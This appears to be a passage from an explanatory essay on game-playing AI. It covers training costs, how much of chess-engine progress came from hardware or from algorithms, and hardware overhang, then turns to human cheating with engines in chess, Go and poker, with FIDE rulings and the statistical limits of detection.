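| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | 50 billion |

A competing team made the rough estimate of DeepNash's cost, based on a DeepNash developer's memory of how long the run took. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, DeepNash cost more than 35 times as much as Ataraxos. Newer chips may explain part of the difference in cost, but not why Ataraxos needed only about 1/34 as many games.

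During play, Ataraxos used one H100, a data-centre GPU, for about 1.3 seconds per move. The move network alone takes about four milliseconds, so a chip 250 times slower could choose a move in one second. Sokota and colleagues tested the network without search in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. It won 50-game matches against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, lost 26 games to 21, with three draws. When the program also used search, it beat him 31 to 14, with five draws.

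Training was also inexpensive for Generals.io, a real-time game in which players expand their territory across a map they can see only in part. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four GPUs. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The researchers wrote a simulator that generates training games at more than 40 million frames per second on one GPU. Ataraxos also used a simulator built for GPUs, which processed millions of board positions per second. These speeds are possible because the rules of both games are simple enough to program exactly.

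## How much of the gain came from hardware and how much from algorithms

The simulators behind Ataraxos and the Generals.io program are fast because their developers wrote them for modern GPUs, so it is hard to say how much of the speed comes from the chips and how much from the code. Chess poses the same problem over a longer period. In benchmarks collected for *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), Stockfish 8 searched 127,000 positions per second on a Pentium III from 1999 and 71 million on a high-end home processor from 2021, a 560-fold increase. Programmers also replaced most parts of chess engines over the same years.

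### Four combinations of program and computer

The direct way to separate the two influences is to take a program and a computer from each period and rate all four combinations. The ratings in this table are invented:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 2800 |
| New program | 3000 | 3200 |

The total gain is 800 points. Changing the computer first adds 400 points, and then changing the program adds another 400, so hardware accounts for half the gain. In the other order, the program adds 600 points and the computer 200, so hardware accounts for a quarter. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the faster computer helps the new program less than it helps the old one.

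The shares credited to hardware and software also depend on the unit. Instead of using rating points, one can estimate how much faster a computer the old program would need to match the new one, and compare that speedup with the actual improvement in computer speed. A software improvement equivalent to a 32-fold speedup counts as five doublings, however many rating points it adds. The invented table doesn't show the speedup needed, because the old program on the new computer is still 200 points weaker than the new program on the old one.

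Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered up to $10,000 for a test of this kind in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021). Hippke replied with a plan to rate all four combinations for 1997 and 2021, but the experiments he published that summer cover only parts of the table.

### What each halving of speed costs

Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 without a neural network. He started from its rating of 3302 on a published list, where it had 15 minutes for 40 moves on an old 2.4 GHz processor. That was enough for about 17.5 million positions per move. He then played the engine against a copy of itself with half as much time, halved the time again, and added up the differences:

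| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost in this halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 20 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 28 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

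The losses measured for single halvings are unreliable. Hippke played only 100 games for the first one, so its margin of error is larger than the 14-point difference, and the losses fluctuate even in the lower half of the table, where he played 1,000 games per step. Averages over groups of four are less noisy. The average loss per halving was about 24 points in the first four, 101 in the next four and 225 in the last four.

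The lowest ratings are probably too low, because games between copies of one engine exaggerate differences and the exaggeration adds up from step to step. The games at the lowest ratings were also extremely short. Hippke's computer examined about 7.8 million positions per second, so a move with 4,300 positions took about half a millisecond, and small delays in passing moves between the programs could have affected the results. But an earlier version of the experiment, in which he limited the number of positions and used older engines for calibration, produced the same pattern, with the last halving lowering the rating by 309 points.

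Other engines also gain less from each doubling as they get more time, although the decline starts sooner in some than in others. Forum users usually assume 70 points per doubling. Stockfish 8 fell below that at around a million positions per move, while Houdini 3 did so only above four million. The website Rebel reports the same effect in Stockfish 9. In Go, Grace cites tests from 2008 and 2011 in which a doubling added roughly 100 points at first and then less and less.

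Part of the decline comes from slower games ending in draws more often, which narrows the differences between ratings. On one large rating list, draws made up 31.0% of games at 40 moves in 4 minutes and 37.2% at 40 moves in 40 minutes, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. An engine that already makes few losing mistakes also has less to gain from searching further.

The value of faster hardware therefore depends heavily on how strong the engine already is. An eightfold speedup raises Stockfish 8's rating by 813 points at the bottom of Hippke's table, from 1903 to 2716, but by only 62 points at the top, from 3240 to 3302.

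### Champion strength on a computer from the 1990s

A hardware overhang is a state in which existing computers could do much more with better algorithms. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated that the oldest computer on which Stockfish 8 could play chess at Kasparov's level was a 100 MHz 486, a home-computer processor introduced in 1994. PC engines running on the hardware of their own time did not reach that level until about 2005 or 2006, so home computers could have run a champion-strength program roughly ten years before anyone wrote one. Hippke estimated that, at its largest, the overhang was a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

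When Hippke repeated the experiment in 2021, he dated the earliest suitable home computer to 1997 instead, but his figures suggest that an older machine would have been enough. In his table, a rating of 2850 corresponds to about 80,000 positions per move, which is consistent with the figure of fewer than 100,000 from the amateur experiment with capped searches. At 22.5 seconds per move, the pace on which the starting rating is based, a computer would need to search about 3,600 positions per second. Hippke's benchmarks give 1,000 for a 386 processor from 1989 and 6,200 for a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. At three minutes per move, as in Kasparov's match with Deep Blue, even the 386 would be fast enough in theory.

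The 386 result is hard to believe, since programmers had to rebuild Stockfish 8 for such old processors and a computer of that age had very little memory. A mid-1990s home computer is a more cautious estimate, and it too has weak points:

- Hippke did not play the games on old computers. He slowed the engine down on a modern one and matched its speed to old processors, using benchmarks from the web. He put the error in computation at about 20% in 2020, but in 2021 he conceded that the match between speed and year could be off by a factor of a few.
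- The engine kept a modern amount of memory. Hippke cites tests in which memory was worth only a few rating points, but they did not reproduce a computer from 1994.
- The games were much faster than tournament games, and the ratings come from a list of engines, not from games against humans.

Not all of these errors favour the old computer. Stockfish's developers wrote it for modern processors, and Hippke thinks a version adapted to old ones might run a few times faster. Few people have tried new engines on slow processors. In *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament*, Petersen played Stockfish 12 on an emulated 90 MHz processor against old Mephisto chess computers, but another forum member doubted that the emulator reproduced the processor's speed accurately.

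The overhang was far larger when measured against Deep Blue than against contemporary PCs. At its average speed in the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, nearly 300,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needs for a rating of 2850. This ratio overstates the difference in computation, because Deep Blue's chips wasted much of their time and the two machines did different amounts of work per position, but neither effect is large enough to account for all of it.

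Neural networks reduce the overhang because old computers are badly suited to them. In Hippke's tests, the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero reached a rating of about 3000 on a simulated 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed half as much computation to reach the same rating. Larger networks would not fit in such a machine's memory.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke then ran the opposite test, with an old engine on newer hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), he compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. For each year, he chose a good home processor costing less than $1,000. The newer processor ran Stockfish about eight times as fast.

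Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to play equally well (uncertainty range 30 to 35). Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computation raised its rating by 189 points. The two versions were 379 points apart on an independent rating list and 631 points apart in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke divided 189 by each of these gaps and concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress.

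That calculation uses the wrong total. The rating list compares both versions on the same processor, so the 379 points contain only the software gain. If the two effects add up, the total gain is 379 + 189 = 568 points, and hardware's share is a third:

| Way of counting | Software | Hardware | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, independent rating list | 379 | 189 | 33% |
| Points, Stockfish's own tests | 631 | 189 | 23% |
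| Doublings of computation | 5 | 3 | 38% |

The 379-point total is the better of the two because it comes from games against many different engines, not just games between versions of Stockfish.

The figures are not fully consistent. Three doublings added 189 points, or 63 each. The remaining two would have to add 95 each to close a gap of 379 points, although later doublings normally add less than earlier ones. Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, while the list's games lasted several minutes, which may explain the mismatch. If all five doublings added 63 points each, the software gain would be 315 points and hardware's share would again be 38%.

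Even a third may be slightly too high an estimate of hardware's share. The 2013 processor had four cores and the 2021 processor had 16, so most of the eightfold increase came from additional cores, and an engine gains less from more cores than from a faster one. Grace quotes a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling the speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40. By that rule, one doubling of speed and two of cores would add 140 points, while three doublings of speed would add 180.

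### Programs that suit bigger computers

Christiano wanted to divide progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers. The third category matters because programmers write for the machines they have. A pruning method that works only in deep searches doesn't help a slow computer, and engines now keep large tables of positions that would not fit in an old computer's memory. Stockfish's 2026 release notes describe changes that let version 18 use the instructions of modern processors.

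Christiano proposed two matches to measure how much of the gain came from software. The first runs the old engine on hardware from its own period and finds how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. This measures how much better the new software is at what the old software was designed to do. The second runs the new engine on modern hardware and finds how much computation the old engine needs to keep up. The second match should show a larger gain because it also includes adaptation to bigger computers. Christiano gave the example of a new engine that needs only 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware.

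Christiano used Hippke's data to estimate how much software and hardware each reduced the cost of reaching 1995 strength. He compared the Fritz version that won the 1995 computer world championship with Stockfish 8. A team with the newer software could have won in 1995 with about one fiftieth of the computation, while one running the old software on modern hardware could have won at less than a thousandth of the cost. The software gain equals five or six doublings and the hardware gain at least ten, so hardware was clearly the larger factor.

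The second match supports the opposite conclusion. Christiano concluded that old software could not reach 2015 strength at any realistic speed, so better software was essential. Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern computer, and it lost all 1,000 games to a recent version of Stockfish. This shows only that the gap was very large, because a player that loses every game has no measurable rating, and the adaptor that connected Rebel to the test program also took up some of its time.

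One reply to Christiano sketched a formula in which hardware dominates early and software late. Let C be computation and t time, and suppose the rating follows

rating = ln(ln C) + t

The first term represents hardware, which has strongly diminishing returns, and the second represents steady progress in software. If computation grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, the rating is ln t + t, which rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. Hardware contributes more to that rate until t = 1, after which software does. The formula leaves out all constants and nobody fitted it to data, but it accounts for both of Christiano's answers without any change in the pace of either factor.

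Czub (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, asked whether progress had come from algorithms or from hardware. In a forum dispute over this question, a programmer writing as syzygy pointed to a test of Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, against a version of Stockfish from April 2020, just before Stockfish added a neural network. Both engines ran on one core of the same computer, and Fruit lost badly despite having 1,000 times as much thinking time.

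By this measure, fifteen years of software improvements were worth at least ten doublings. Syzygy estimated that a single core became less than ten times faster over that period, which is at most about three doublings. Hardware would then account for a quarter of the gain or less, though its share would be larger if the estimate included the additional cores. The games were extremely fast for Stockfish, and the thread has no written score.

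Czub proposed a stricter test of software progress. He argued that if the progress was really algorithmic, a modern program should fit into the 64 kilobytes of a dedicated chess computer and beat the programs written for it around 1991. Syzygy replied that by this logic there had been no progress since Alan Turing in 1948, because the programmers of the 1980s also had better hardware than their predecessors. Czub's test would measure only the improvements that don't depend on bigger machines, which is the first of Christiano's three parts.

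The shares credited to hardware and algorithms also depend on the assumed speedup. Before his experiments, Hippke guessed that algorithms accounted for 70% of the progress over 25 years. He credited Stockfish's developers with 700 points in eight years, and hardware with 375 points for a speedup of about 400-fold. But at his assumed 70 points per doubling, a 400-fold speedup would add about 600 points, making the shares nearly equal. A gain of 375 points would require a speedup of about 40-fold.

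### What long-run correlations can show

The experiments cover a few engines over limited periods. Thompson and colleagues compared 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 by rating and positions per second. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with 242 more rating points, and differences in computation accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.88). They leave only the remaining 12% for other factors, such as algorithms that improved independently of computing power. For 104 Go programs, the corresponding figures were 246 points and 49%.

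An R² of 0.88 measures how closely the programs follow a straight line on a graph, not how much of the progress hardware caused. Any two quantities that rise steadily for sixty years will follow each other closely, whether or not one causes the other. In the same study, the calendar year accounts for 88% of the variation in chess computation. Anything else that grew steadily over the period, such as the number of search methods programmers knew, would therefore also fit the ratings well.

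The figure of 242 points has the same problem, because it includes the effect of any better algorithms that arrived at the same time as faster computers. Chess programs used about 38% more computation each year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, this would add 34 points a year, or 90% of the 37.6 points that programs gained, leaving less than 4 points for pruning, move ordering and better evaluation. Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of hardware, because it rises when a programmer writes faster code and falls when the evaluation becomes more thorough.

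In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues ran a stricter check that compared changes in rating and computation from one program to the next, rather than their levels. This removes the shared upward trend. In chess, the gain per tenfold increase in computation fell to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and the R² fell to 0.03. That gain corresponds to about 13 points a year, or a third of the total, but the uncertainty is so large that hardware's share could be anywhere from zero to three quarters. The effect held up better in Go, at 209 points with a standard error of 37.

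The paper gives two reasons to think that more computation caused the gains. Engineers in each field have shown by experiment that more computation improves results, and the owners of these systems spent large sums on computing power, which they probably wouldn't have done if it didn't help. The paper concedes that the experimental evidence may be weaker for chess after 1997, because hardware became cheaper and teams may have taken less care to prove that extra computation helped. It also notes that the stricter check requires an immediate effect, although programmers may need time to make full use of new computers.

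These arguments support the claim that computation improves play, which Hippke's table confirms, but they don't establish how much of the historical gain it caused. Thompson and colleagues conclude that half or more of all improvement came from computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". This counts the third of Christiano's parts as hardware, whereas comparing old and new programs on the same modern computer counts it as software. The two approaches can therefore give very different shares from the same facts.

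Grace found in 2013 that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades. Noisy estimates were consistent with hardware supplying roughly half of this. If each doubling of computing power added 60 points and power doubled every two years, hardware would supply 30 of the 50 points a year. In Go, she also attributed around half of the gain to hardware. Across six fields, including factoring and physics simulations, the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

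Much of the uncertainty concerns how many rating points a doubling of processor speed adds. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its rating list to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and programs gained 120 points on average. Grace subtracted typical gains for the cores and the operating system, which left only 0 to 30 points for the doubled speed.

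She also rejected an older estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn, who compared the extra search depth that hardware allowed between 1978 and 1989 with the rise in the best programs' ratings and got 200 points per ply. That figure holds only if software made no progress in those eleven years. The regression by Thompson and colleagues has the same weakness over a longer period.

Grace's figures predate AlphaGo and Stockfish's use of neural networks. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats them "with low confidence" and says nobody there has examined the topic carefully since.

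### Computation used to develop the programs

Comparing an old program with a new one counts every improvement in the new program as a software gain, including those that took a great deal of computation to find. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had produced with larger computers than the old engine's developers could afford, because he was interested in what human research achieves and counting that knowledge would exaggerate it.

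By the release of Stockfish 16, Fishtest, the volunteer network that tests changes to Stockfish, could use tens of thousands of processor cores, according to the Stockfish project. Modern improvements are so small that developers can't detect them without this much testing. For example, NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025) records a change to the rule for reducing search depth at certain positions. The change passed its first test after 141,120 short games, with 36,860 wins and 36,390 losses, which corresponds to a gain of about 1.2 rating points.

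At Fishtest's average of about a minute per game, this one test would take a single core 98 days. In Hippke's benchmarks, a Pentium III from 1999 is about 35 times slower than one core of the 2021 processor. It would need more than nine years to play the same number of games at the same quality, so a programmer who had the same idea in 1999 could not have confirmed that it worked.

The opponents in Czub's thread agreed on this point. Chris Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, wrote that most of the progress was "hardware enabled", because large memories and fast searches allowed previously impossible methods. Syzygy called the progress in software massive and said the internet and the ability to run many fast test games had made it possible.

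Christiano preferred Stockfish 8 to later versions because it has no neural network, and training one takes far more computation than anyone had in 1995. Choosing Stockfish 8 excludes only part of the computation used in development, because the developers also used Fishtest to choose and tune its search rules.

Some kinds of stored knowledge add little playing strength. Endgame tables, which take computers a long time to work out in advance, list the correct result for every position with a few pieces. Hippke put their value at about 50 rating points. *Useful data* reproduces tests by Stockfish's developers in which the tables added 14 to 17 points to versions 6 to 11 and only 2.7 points to version 15. Stockfish's neural network was worth about 250 points by 2023, helped by training data from Leela's volunteers.

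Nobody has measured how much of Stockfish's total gain depended on the computation used to develop it. Switching off a search method takes one line of code, but finding out how strong the engine would be without Fishtest would mean developing it again with only a few test games per idea.

This third factor is also relevant to the best-known argument for the importance of hardware, Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that general methods, mainly search and learning, that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Hippke summarises the essay as saying that computation contributes orders of magnitude and clever algorithms a factor of two or less.

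Chess contradicts that version of the argument, because eight years of work on Stockfish were worth a factor of 32. It fits Sutton's broader point much better. In 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted handwritten evaluation rules refined over many years, because a network trained on computer-generated scores was much stronger. This was progress in software, but it depended on methods that turn computation into playing strength.

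### Go and poker, where the chips had little time to improve

In chess, a phone won a tournament against grandmasters 12 years after Deep Blue's match, and it took another five years for a phone to clearly reach champion strength. Chips improved greatly in that time. In Go and poker, the comparable shifts took two or three years. In Hippke's comparison, home processors became eight times as fast in eight years, and at that rate chips would only about double in speed in two and a half years.

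The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 used 48 TPUs. By 2017, AlphaGo Zero used four, and its rating in DeepMind's tests was more than 1,400 points higher. If the regression by Thompson and colleagues described cause and effect, a tenfold cut in computation should have lowered the rating by about 250 points. Google announced a faster generation of TPUs in 2017, so better chips may have contributed, but software must account for most of the change.

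Much of that software came from training, however. AlphaGo Zero probably needed thousands of TPUs to learn to play well on four, so the saving during play depended on a large amount of computation in training. KataGo then reduced the training too, using about one fiftieth as many GPU-years as ELF OpenGo on the same type of GPU, so none of that saving came from faster chips.

The reductions in computation were even larger in poker. Pluribus used about 1/1,200 of the core-hours that Libratus used for training two and a half years earlier, although they played different versions of the game. Modicum and Baby Tartanian8 played the same version, and Baby Tartanian8 used nearly 3,000 times as much computation for training, a difference of more than eleven doublings. Modicum did more computation during play, but it would have to play tens of millions of hands before the extra computation equaled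 what it saved in training. Faster chips can account for perhaps one of those doublings, since the two programs were two years apart.

Poker also had a hardware overhang. When Modicum appeared in 2018, four-core home computers had been on sale for about ten years. An early model with enough added memory could probably have run Modicum, though more slowly, long before a supercomputer first beat the leading specialists.

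## Cheating with chess engines

Once a phone could play at world-champion strength, a player could cheat at chess without an accomplice. Until then, getting help during a tournament game usually required a strong player, or a helper with a computer outside the hall, and a way to get the advice to the board. Chess engines for phones are free, run silently without a connection, and take only seconds to find a better move than any human is likely to find.

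### What a few hints are worth

A cheat doesn't need the engine for the whole game. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured the value of occasional hints in games between two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of about 1500. A full-strength copy watched and could choose White's move a limited number of times. Without help, White scored 0.51 points per game. The table gives White's average score over a million games per setting:

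| Hints allowed per game | Hints at random moments | Hints at well-chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

The well-timed hints followed a simpler timing rule in the tests with three and four hints than in those with one and two, so the small gain from two to three understates the value of the third hint. Timing matters far more than the number of hints. Five randomly timed hints raised the score only to 0.59, because most moves in a game are easy or unimportant.

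These scores are probably too high for humans, who waste more of their advantages. In positions at move 30 where White could expect 0.75 points, the weakened engine scored 0.81, but Lichess players rated about 1500 scored 0.64. Keren subtracts an average gap of 0.08 and estimates that one good hint would raise a human's score to 0.63. The true figure may be lower, because a good hint produces the most favourable positions, where the gap was about twice as large.

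No one in this experiment played at grandmaster level, and the effect could be larger or smaller for strong players. They make fewer mistakes for an engine to correct, but they also make better use of an advantage. Regan found that expected score rises about 60% more steeply with the engine's evaluation for players rated around 2600 than for those rated around 1600.

### Cases that ended in a ruling

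In April 2015, officials at the Dubai Open caught the Georgian grandmaster Gaioz Nigalidze analysing his sixth-round game against Tigran Petrosian on an electronic device. The chief arbiter declared the game lost for Nigalidze and expelled him. Digital Trends reported that the device was logged into his Facebook account, and Chess Daily News (2015) reported that he admitted guilt. FIDE's ruling, *Allegations of cheating against GM Nigalidze in Dubai Open, 2015* (2015), found that he had used an engine on an iPod. The ethics commission banned him for three years and revoked his grandmaster title.

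Igors Rausis, a grandmaster and former Latvian champion, was caught with a phone in a toilet cubicle at the Strasbourg Open in 2019. He confessed to several violations, and FIDE took away his grandmaster title and banned him for six years, twice as long as Nigalidze. He later changed his name to Isa Kasimi and died in 2024, before the ban ended, according to Chess.com's obituary, *Isa Kasimi (Igors Rausis) 1961-2024*.

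The ruling in the case of Kirill Shevchenko, a top-100 grandmaster, depended heavily on physical evidence and a confession. At the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024, his opponents found his behaviour suspicious from the start, and the arbiters noticed that he kept returning to the same bathroom cubicle, where a phone was later found. Shevchenko wrote to FIDE that during his game against Francisco Vallejo Pons he had gone to the toilet several times, used the phone and opened the Lichess app.

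He later argued that he had only attempted to cheat and should be banned for no more than 12 months. The first panel banned him for three years, with one year suspended, but let him keep his title. Both sides appealed. In FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025), the appeal panel held that an attempt is as serious as a success under the rules, and that he had in any case confessed to cheating. It upheld the ban and revoked his title. It disregarded an allegation that he had left a second phone in the bathroom, because nobody had produced evidence for it.

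In another case, FIDE banned a player for two years in April 2026 after arbiters found a phone in his shoe. They found it during a check after the fifth round of the Ljubljana Chess Festival in spring 2025, according to FIDE's *EDC Case no. 2 2026* (2026). Kommersant's *FIDE дисквалифицировала шахматиста за спрятанный в ботинке телефон* reports that a chess app was open and showed the position from the game he had just finished. The player was a minor rated below 1800. In setting the ban, FIDE counted his age and inexperience in his favour and his refusal to cooperate against him.

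Other cheats have gone undetected. A player from Singapore emailed FIDE more than two years after a 2019 tournament in the Netherlands and confessed that he had used a phone to find moves in four games. The arbiters had never suspected him, according to Chess.com's *dutch chess player kicked out of tournament hid phone in sock*. FIDE suspended him for two years.

FIDE's *List of Decisions* includes 16 cases from 2019 to 2025 brought by its Fair Play Commission, which investigates cheating. Not all of them concern engines. Two of the 2025 cases ended in bans of six months and three years, but the list doesn't give the offences. These 16 cases can't show how common cheating over the board is, because they include only players who were caught or confessed.

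### Accusations without proof

In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup and suggested that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating online at 12 and 16 but denied cheating in person. He sued Carlsen, Chess.com and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura for $100 million. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura criticises FIDE’s anti-cheating measures at Candidates tournament* (2026). Niemann and Chess.com ended their legal dispute later that year, and the site let him return.

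FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament without a valid reason. Its list of decisions, which includes cases up to 2025, contains none against Niemann. The accusation that he cheated over the board therefore remains unproven.

Vladimir Kramnik, who lost to Deep Fritz in 2006, has become the best-known accuser. From late 2024 he published statistics from the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky's online games and claimed that they pointed to cheating. He also drew attention to recordings in which Naroditsky looked away from the screen. Naroditsky, who died in 2025 at age 29, denied cheating. Brown (2026) points out in *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* that the allegations are unproven.

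In July 2026 FIDE's ethics commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. According to Lenta.ru's *Дисквалификация российского гроссмейстера Владимира Крамника* (2026), his violations included harassment, unfounded public accusations and refusal to cooperate with the Fair Play Commission. The ethics commission rejected other charges for lack of evidence, including one that he had damaged FIDE's reputation. Kramnik called the decision unlawful and said he would appeal.

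### Comparing a player's moves with an engine's

The best-known method for judging from a player's moves whether they cheated comes from Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. His tests were used in Shevchenko's case.

Strong players often choose the same move as an engine, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself prove cheating. Agreement also depends on the position, because many positions have one obvious move, such as recapturing a queen, while others have several that are almost equally good. Regan therefore used an engine to score nearly every legal move in thousands of games by players rated from 1600 to 2700. From these scores, his model estimates how often a player of a given rating should agree with the engine in the positions that arose in a game. It leaves out the first eight moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and positions in which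 one side is more than three pawns ahead.

Suppose the model expects a player to match the engine in 55% of 150 positions, but the player matches it in 70%. If each position is treated as an independent trial with the same probability, the calculation is:

- standard error: √(0.55 × 0.45 / 150) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points
- z-score: (70 − 55) / 4.1 ≈ 3.7

The z-score is the number of standard errors between the observed and expected rates. An honest player would reach 3.7 by luck about once in 9,000 tests.

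How strongly this result suggests cheating depends on how many players are tested. Among 100,000 honest players, about 11 would exceed this level by chance. Someone who tests all of them and publishes the most extreme results will accuse innocent people.

The share of flagged players who are innocent also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 players cheat and the test catches half of them. It flags 50 cheaters and 11 honest players, so about one in six flagged players is innocent. If only 10 players cheat, it flags 5 cheaters and the same 11 honest players, so most flagged players are innocent.

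FIDE's rules reflect the risk of false positives. In Shevchenko's case, the Fair Play Commission cited a regulation that allows a z-score of 2.5 or more as evidence if there is other evidence too. About 620 of every 100,000 honest players would score above 2.5 by chance. A phone found in the player's cubicle makes the same score far more convincing, because very few honest players would have both against them.

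The choice of games can also produce a false alarm. The commission said that Shevchenko would have exceeded the 2.5 threshold in three of eight tests if they had covered only his game against Vallejo Pons. It conceded that it would be unfair to pick out one game and ignore the other tests, so there was no usable statistical evidence against him. But it also argued that the tests didn't clear him. He had confessed to using a phone during the Vallejo Pons game, which shows that a player can cheat without leaving reliable statistical evidence.

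### Why occasional help is hard to detect

Most of the difficulty comes from small samples. Regan also converts the quality of a player's moves into a rating. For Kramnik's six games against Deep Fritz, he had 208 usable positions, or about 35 per game, and got a rating of 2740, plus or minus 265 points. That range runs from 2475, below the usual grandmaster standard, to 3005, above the highest human rating ever.

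One hint per game changes at most one position in 35, which raises the rate of agreement by no more than 2.9 percentage points. In the example with 150 positions, this is less than one standard error. An investigator would need about 4,200 positions, or 120 games, to reach a z-score of 3.7, and the player would have to cheat in every game. Yet in Keren's experiment, one well-timed hint raised White's score from 0.51 to 0.71.

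Investigators can look at more than how often a player's moves match an engine's. Keren describes research on networks that learn to predict the moves of humans at a particular rating, or even of one person. A sudden departure from a player's own habits may then be informative even if the overall match with the engine is normal. But players also improve, prepare new openings and have good days, so investigators should rule out other explanations before treating such a departure as evidence of cheating.

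### Checks at tournaments

Nobody could withdraw chess engines once they were free and millions of people had copies. Organisers can only control who has access to one during a game, and the measures they use depend on where the engine is.

If a chess engine runs on a device in the building, arbiters have to find the device. Article 11.3.2 of FIDE's Laws of Chess restricts electronic devices, and players can be penalised even if nobody shows that they used one. A player who refused a metal scan received a one-year ban. At the Grenke Chess Festival in April 2026, Carlsen reported an 18-year-old opponent for taking a selfie with him at the board. The ban on phones applied to her even though there was no suggestion that she was cheating (Padgett, *Chess grandmaster poses for selfie with teenage rival*).

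An accomplice running the engine elsewhere needs to know the current position and send a move back. Delaying the online broadcast makes the advice arrive too late if the accomplice relies on it to follow the game, and signal monitoring can reveal or block the message. Neither measure stops an engine that runs entirely on a player's own phone. FIDE was already using metal detectors, phone blockers and random checks at the time of Nigalidze's case.

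At the 2026 Candidates tournament in Cyprus, which decides who plays for the world championship, staff scanned the players before and after each game. Nakamura called this "complete nonsense" and compared it to the treatment of spies. FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, told Reuters that most players wanted strict measures and that physical checks had hardly changed since 2024. He said the additional equipment monitored signals without requiring further searches.

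Smaller tournaments are harder to protect because they have more players and less money. Rulings also take time. FIDE took more than ten months to reach a final decision on Shevchenko, although he had confessed within days. In the Ljubljana case, the Fair Play Commission filed its complaint in December 2025, months after the event, and the ruling came in April 2026.

FIDE can ban cheats for one month to 15 years, or for life in exceptional cases, according to its Fair Play Commission. The standard of proof is "comfortable satisfaction", which is less than certainty and allows a panel to rely on circumstantial evidence.

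### Online chess

Online players can run an engine on the device they are playing on or on another one beside it. The platform can't search a player's room, so it has to rely mainly on the moves, their timing and whatever else its software records.

Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for fair-play violations, including those of a few grandmasters, according to Keren. The site has about 200 million members, so a year of closures at that rate would equal 0.6% of its membership. This percentage doesn't measure how many people cheat, because many members rarely play, one person can open several accounts, and the figure leaves out cheaters the site hasn't caught.

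The figure also depends on Chess.com's judgement about which accounts to close, and outsiders can't check how many closures were mistakes. A rise in closures could mean more cheating, better detection or a lower threshold for closing accounts.

### Go and poker

Professional Go has the same problem. KataGo is free and needs only one consumer graphics card to beat professionals. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association suspended a teenage professional for a year for using AI during an online game. Investigators can compare a player's moves with KataGo's choices, much as Regan does in chess, but as in chess, this can raise false alarms and may miss a player who takes only a few hints.

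An online poker player can see everything an assistant program needs, namely their own cards, the public cards and the betting. Poker sites prohibit such real-time assistance. Detecting it takes a different kind of comparison because a good poker strategy involves varying one's actions in the same situation. If a program recommends calling 60% of the time and folding the rest, either action is consistent with its advice. Investigators must therefore compare frequencies over many hands, and a player who memorised a program's strategy before the game may produce much the same frequencies.

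Brown and Sandholm could keep the code of Pluribus private, which was no longer possible for chess engines. But they published the method, and Pluribus was cheap to train, so withholding the code could probably only delay others from building something similar.

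## How quickly general AI capabilities reach small devices

Large language models, the general models behind chatbots, are also moving onto home computers and phones. In 2025, the best models that fit on a single consumer GPU matched the strongest models of 6 to 12 months earlier on common tests. This delay is harder to measure than the one in chess or Go, because a general model has no champion to beat and the result depends on which tasks the testers choose.

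### How developers make a language model small

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its neural network has billions of weights, also called parameters, and an ordinary model uses almost all of them for every token. A model with fewer weights needs less memory and computation but usually performs worse.

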